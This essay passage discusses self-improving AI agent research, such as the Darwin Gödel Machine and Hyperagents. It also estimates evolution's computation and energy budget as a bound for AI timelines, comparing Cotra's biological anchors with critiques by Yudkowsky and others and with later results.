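Some AI systems search for improvements to their own code. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead. The system starts with one coding agent, which edits its own code to produce a new agent, and tests the new agent on programming problems. It keeps every agent that can still edit code, including mediocre ones, because a later improvement may build on them. After 80 new agents, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. Versions that kept no archive of agents, or in which an unimproved agent made all the changes, did worse.

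Eighty candidates is very few compared with evolution, but each test is expensive. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a full run on SWE-bench costs $13,000 with either its own method or the Darwin Gödel Machine, and most of that is for testing. At 270,000 J per dollar, that is 3.5 × 10⁹ J. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $370, or 10⁸ J, which is roughly a million times the energy used to test one of Winfield's robot controllers. Other systems run more tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves agents together with the programs that judge them. It capped one experiment at 1,024 evaluations to limit the cost, and it cites an earlier system that used 8,000 on a single task.

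A less energy-intensive approach is to predict which changes are worth testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) scores proposed edits before anyone runs them. The paper also lists a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that solved 78.3% of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench. That system used a newer language model, so its score is not due to the search alone.

### Clune's proposal

Jeff Clune, who co-wrote *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had argued for a much more thorough use of search. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two routes to general AI. Researchers can invent the necessary parts one by one and then work out how to combine dozens or hundreds of them, or they can build an "AI-generating algorithm" that finds the parts itself. This algorithm would have to search for network designs, learning rules, and the environments in which the networks learn. Clune thought the second route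 was somewhat more likely to succeed first, though he was highly uncertain, and he considered generating environments the hardest part.

Clune argued mainly that learned solutions had repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in AI, much as Sutton observed, and that evolution, a simple algorithm, had already produced general intelligence. Clune acknowledged that evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation", so the proposal depends on finding a shortcut that keeps whatever made evolution work. The existence of humans proves that the route is possible but is no evidence that such a shortcut exists.

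Researchers have since made progress on each part. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better agent designs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) tries to evolve a learned optimiser, a procedure for improving solutions, from scratch. An automated process produced the programming environments in *daVinci-Env*, but the collection is fixed, so the environments do not get harder as the models improve.

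The most ambitious attempt so far, which Clune also co-wrote, is *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It let a system edit the procedure that proposes its changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. The system developed a memory and a way to track its own results. The improvement procedures it evolved while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped with marking Olympiad mathematics. But the experiments used fixed benchmarks and a language model whose weights never changed, and *Hyperagents* does not claim to show improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

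All these systems begin with a language model that gradient descent has already trained on human text. They search for better ways to use or extend an intelligence that others have already spent energy to produce, whereas Clune's algorithm would have to produce one from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues came closer to starting from scratch by evolving a small model from random weights, but people had designed its network, and it too learned from human writing.

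## What evolution's cost says about when AI will arrive

Forecasters have used estimates of evolution's total computation to argue that human-level AI will arrive by a certain date. They reason that engineers can do at least as well as a blind process, so they should be able to build such an AI once they can afford that much computation. This argument gives only a latest date, and it depends on how much computation evolution used, whether the same amount would produce intelligence again, and whether anyone could ever afford it.

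### Could engineers rerun evolution?

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably do so too before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that someone could accept this for two reasons. Evolution's success might suggest that the problem is not very hard, so that engineers will find their own solution, but this optimism about engineers needs support from outside biology. Or computers might become fast enough to repeat evolution itself, which depends on numbers that we can estimate.

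Chalmers also expected that if artificial evolution produced an AI, researchers could soon improve the process and evolve something more intelligent. Winfield replied that artificial evolution would take a prohibitive amount of energy, but Winfield's own bounds for natural evolution make this uncertain. At the world's 2010 rate of energy use, 539 exajoules (5.39 × 10²⁰ J) a year, the upper bound equals about 11 billion years of use, while the corrected lower bound equals only a year and a half. No company could pay for even the smaller amount, though better hardware or a more efficient search might reduce the energy needed to an affordable level. Winfield's objection also doesn't apply to today's leading models, which are trained by gradient descent rather than artificial evolution.

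Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a simple model, perhaps 1 FLOP/s with a cruder one and up to 10¹⁰ with a very detailed one. The computer also has to run a billion times faster than real life:

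10²⁵ neurons × (1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s) × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

The paper gives the low end as 10³¹ FLOP/s, but its inputs imply 10³⁴ FLOP/s, a thousand times more. A computer running at that higher rate for a year would perform 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ for all animal nervous systems.

The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, reaching 10³⁴ FLOP/s would take about 120 years and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190. Progress has since been faster, because companies have spent far more and AI chips use less precise arithmetic. By early 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but that is 50 trillion times too slow for the low estimate of 10³⁴.

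Shulman and Bostrom did not know how much computation engineers would save by avoiding evolution's waste, and suggested that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 25 would reduce the low estimate to what a phone can do, but saving 5 would leave it far beyond any computer, so the calculation cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 forecast divides its probability among several biological comparisons. Each gives an estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. The table follows Epoch AI's summary.

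| Assumed training requirement | Median estimate in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a neural network with a brain's processing power (three versions) | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| The same, but with only as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

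At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. Cotra's median is much higher, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor instead assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection.

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount of computation. The forecast assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on one training run can rise to 1% of the largest economy's output. It gave a chance of about 8% that transformative AI would be possible before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common basis for people's views on timing, after their own reasoning.

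Some readers give the evolution anchor more importance than its 10% weight suggests because they treat it as a soft upper bound on the compute needed. If 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough, someone will probably have found a method that needs less compute by the time anyone can afford that much. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Cotra wrote the forecast, argued in the blog Cold Takes that that much compute would probably become affordable this century.

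Because energy is limited, that prediction of when evolution's computation will become feasible is mostly a guess about how much algorithms will improve. Even at the Landauer limit, as calculated earlier, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take at least 50 years of the world's energy supply. If a single run could use 1% of one year's supply, better algorithms would have to reduce the computation needed at least 5,000-fold, and about 36 billion-fold on hardware as efficient as Grok 4's.

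### Simulating the environment

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP counts only the computation done by nervous systems. Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that anyone repeating evolution would also have to simulate the world those nervous systems respond to, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board.

The extra computation needed to simulate a world depends on how detailed that world must be. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and mentions a weather supercomputer that performs 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds in Cotra's calculation, Minecraft would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the weather supercomputer would perform 6 × 10³² FLOP, both negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP. But a single Minecraft world could not hold 10²¹ worms, and a weather model includes no food or predators.

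Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the equivalent of evolution might be an AI playing fairly simple games for an extremely long time. Simulating the environment would then take little computation compared with simulating the nervous systems. Another commenter calculated that adding 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for an Earth-sized environment to Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOP/s for nervous systems would raise the total by only 40%. This would provide about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for every 10-metre square of the planet's surface, roughly the computing power of a graphics card.

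Dividing that amount among the worms gives each only 4,000 FLOP/s for its surroundings, less than Cotra allows for its nervous system. If each worm needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s instead, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, ten million times Cotra's figure.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely copy nature. A designer could reward reasoning directly and put less emphasis on fast instincts or sharp eyesight. This is plausible, but Winfield thinks artificial evolution needs whole ecosystems, and no experiment has settled the question. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the resources the environment would require, but made little progress and turned to other criticisms.

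Simulating a detailed environment could also delay when a rerun of evolution becomes affordable. Cotra estimated the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from image classifiers, and physics simulations may improve more slowly.

### How lucky was evolution?

If evolution fails to produce intelligence on most planets, engineers who used as many resources as it did on Earth would probably fail too. The observer-selection problem described earlier makes it hard to judge from our own existence how often evolution produces intelligence.

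Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. Easier evolution would produce more observers, so on this assumption intelligence is probably not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this may seem a very strong conclusion to draw from so little evidence. Under a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Every evolved observer comes from a planet that produced intelligence, so the fact that Earth did is not by itself evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, and we need other evidence.

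The timing of evolution provides some evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. In the hard-steps model, intelligence requires several unlikely steps in sequence, each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Most attempts fail, and we hear only about the successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the locks took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The three hardest locks took similar times, although their averages range from 1 to 100 hours. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in 0.2 to 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

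On Earth, intelligence took about 4.4 billion years of a habitable period of perhaps 5.5 billion. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*, so the share of successful planets that finish at least as early as Earth is:

(4.4 ÷ 5.5)ⁿ

This is 21% for seven hard steps, as Hanson found, and about 1% for 20. Earth's history therefore probably did not include dozens of hard steps. The model also implies that probably no more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

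Other intelligent animals provide more evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to large ones capable of tool use probably did not take extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems and the ability to use tools. Crows did too, and one called Betty bent a wire into a hook to reach food. This supports the evolution anchor, which starts with the first neurons. AI developers already have artificial neurons, so luck in the origin of life would not add to the computation they need. But nervous systems themselves may have been a lucky invention that artificial neurons do not fully capture, and only one lineage reached human-level intelligence.

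Erdil estimated how much more computation a simulation of evolution would need without Earth's luck. In a model of how far apart civilisations are in space, roughly one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation within ten billion years. Simulating 10²⁰ Earths would multiply the computation by 10²⁰. Running one simulation for longer takes much less computation, because it keeps the steps it has already completed. With ten hard steps, the chance of success grows as the tenth power of time, so running it 100 times as long multiplies the chance by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

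| Hard steps | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ times |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ times |
| 10 | 100 times |

Erdil's best guess was ten steps, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10⁴³ FLOP. This calculation works only if the steps are about equally hard. Timing can't confirm that they are, because in successful runs hard steps take about the same time regardless of their difficulty. If one step after the first neurons accounted for nearly all the improbability, Cotra's figure could rise by a factor close to 10²⁰.

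### Is biology a guide at all?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects all such comparisons. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

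An earlier forecast shows the risk of using biology to predict when AI will arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Such supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky concludes that the computation needed for AI depends on how much people know about building it, which cannot be inferred from biology.

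Yudkowsky also recalls someone calculating in about 2006 that evolution had used roughly 10⁴³ operations and concluding that AI was a long way off. He considered the number predictably too high as an estimate of what AI would need, because repeating evolution appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and researchers' ideas about that improve over time.

Karnofsky answered that Cotra's report does not rely on evolution as a best guess. Engineering can differ from evolution in every detail without needing more computation, as long as engineers use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He would even be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI improved steadily as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, but computation meets such conditions better than power does.

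A biological energy budget is a safer upper bound for AI when the biological process learns inefficiently. The energy of a childhood would have been a poor bound, since Grok 4's final training run used as much energy as 18,000 upbringings. AI systems still learn far less per joule than a growing child. Natural selection is much easier to beat because it gains very little information from each life. Karnofsky is therefore right that evolution's budget is relevant as a limit, and Yudkowsky is right that it is a bad estimate of what AI will need.

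In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn kept Cotra's framework but reduced the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, judging evolution too inefficient to be much of a guide. That inefficiency is a good reason to doubt that AI will need 10⁴¹ FLOP, but it is also the main reason to think that 10⁴¹ would be enough. Hobbhahn's median date was 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052, and in December 2023 Hobbhahn moved it to 2030 or earlier. The lower weight on the evolution anchor probably had little to do with these earlier dates. Hobbhahn also assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, about twice as fast as Cotra had assumed.

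### The forecast and what happened

Events since 2020 suggest that Cotra's forecast was too slow, and the evolution anchor was not the main reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast with later data on effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. The forecast implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Each year, developers used about 3.6 times as much computation, and better algorithms made that computation about three times as productive.

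Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year instead of 200%. That estimate rested mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI and acknowledged that this was the least researched part of the forecast. The study's rate would have given about 68% a year, still far too low. When the reviewer John Crox put the newer growth figures into an updated version of Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

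The biological anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so the result barely changes if you keep only a middle one, based on a human brain doing tasks that last hours to days. The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is Erdil's upper bound, while Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover even that difference in less than four years.

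Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. He suspected that larger GPT models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, but models kept improving as developers scaled them up. He also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would work sooner than expected or because researchers would find something better. Alexander judges that reasoning basically correct, though he finds that no new approach has yet replaced deep learning.

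Grok 4's final training run, the largest known as of September 2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, the same result would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is more than Cotra's median for the childhood anchor, but about 800 times less than the lowest neural-network median and 800 billion times less than the evolution anchor.

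By late 2026, leading models could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They had not yet met Cotra's test for transformative AI, which is to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But they were much more capable than anyone would expect if transformative AI needed close to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

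This does not refute the upper bound, which can be correct even if it is far too high to help with forecasting. The bound would be wrong only if 10⁴¹ FLOP were not enough, which remains possible because we don't know how lucky evolution was. In 2020, the evolution anchor was a useful argument against people who thought human-level AI was centuries away. The abilities of existing models are now much better evidence against that view.

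### Extrapolating the energy

Evolution's budget in joules cannot provide a date either. Suppose that a training run uses 10¹⁵ J in 2025, about as much as Grok 4's, and that the energy of the largest run doubles every year. After *n* years, it uses 2ⁿ × 10¹⁵ J. To match all the photosynthesis in Earth's history, by Winfield's estimate, it needs:

*n* = log₂(5.7 × 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵) ≈ 52 doublings

That would happen in about 2077. But the run would pass several other limits first.

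| Energy to match | Joules | Doublings from 10¹⁵ J |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the world's annual energy supply | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 12.6 |
| The world's annual energy supply | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 19.2 |
| Direct human ancestors (Winfield, corrected) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 19.6 |
| A year's sunlight absorbed at Earth's surface | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 31.2 |
| All animals during evolution | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ | 44.2 to 47.5 |
| All photosynthesis | 5.7 × 10³⁰ | 52.3 |

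After about 19 doublings, in 2044, one training run would use as much energy as the whole world does in a year. If the world's energy supply grew by 1.7% a year, this would happen only about six months later. By 2057, a single run would need more energy than all the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs in a year. It would take another 20 doublings to match the total energy captured by photosynthesis over the course of evolution.

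For the near future, it is reasonable to assume that the energy used by a training run will double every year. Five doublings give 3.2 × 10¹⁶ J in 2030, close to the bottom of the range that Epoch AI's forecast implies. Recent growth has been faster, about threefold a year, and at that rate a run would match the world's annual energy supply in about 12 years. Growth must therefore slow long before any run comes close to the energy of all photosynthesis.

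AI could continue to improve even if the energy used by each training run stopped growing. If each year chips kept doing 40% more computation per joule and algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient, effective computation would still grow about 4.2-fold a year.
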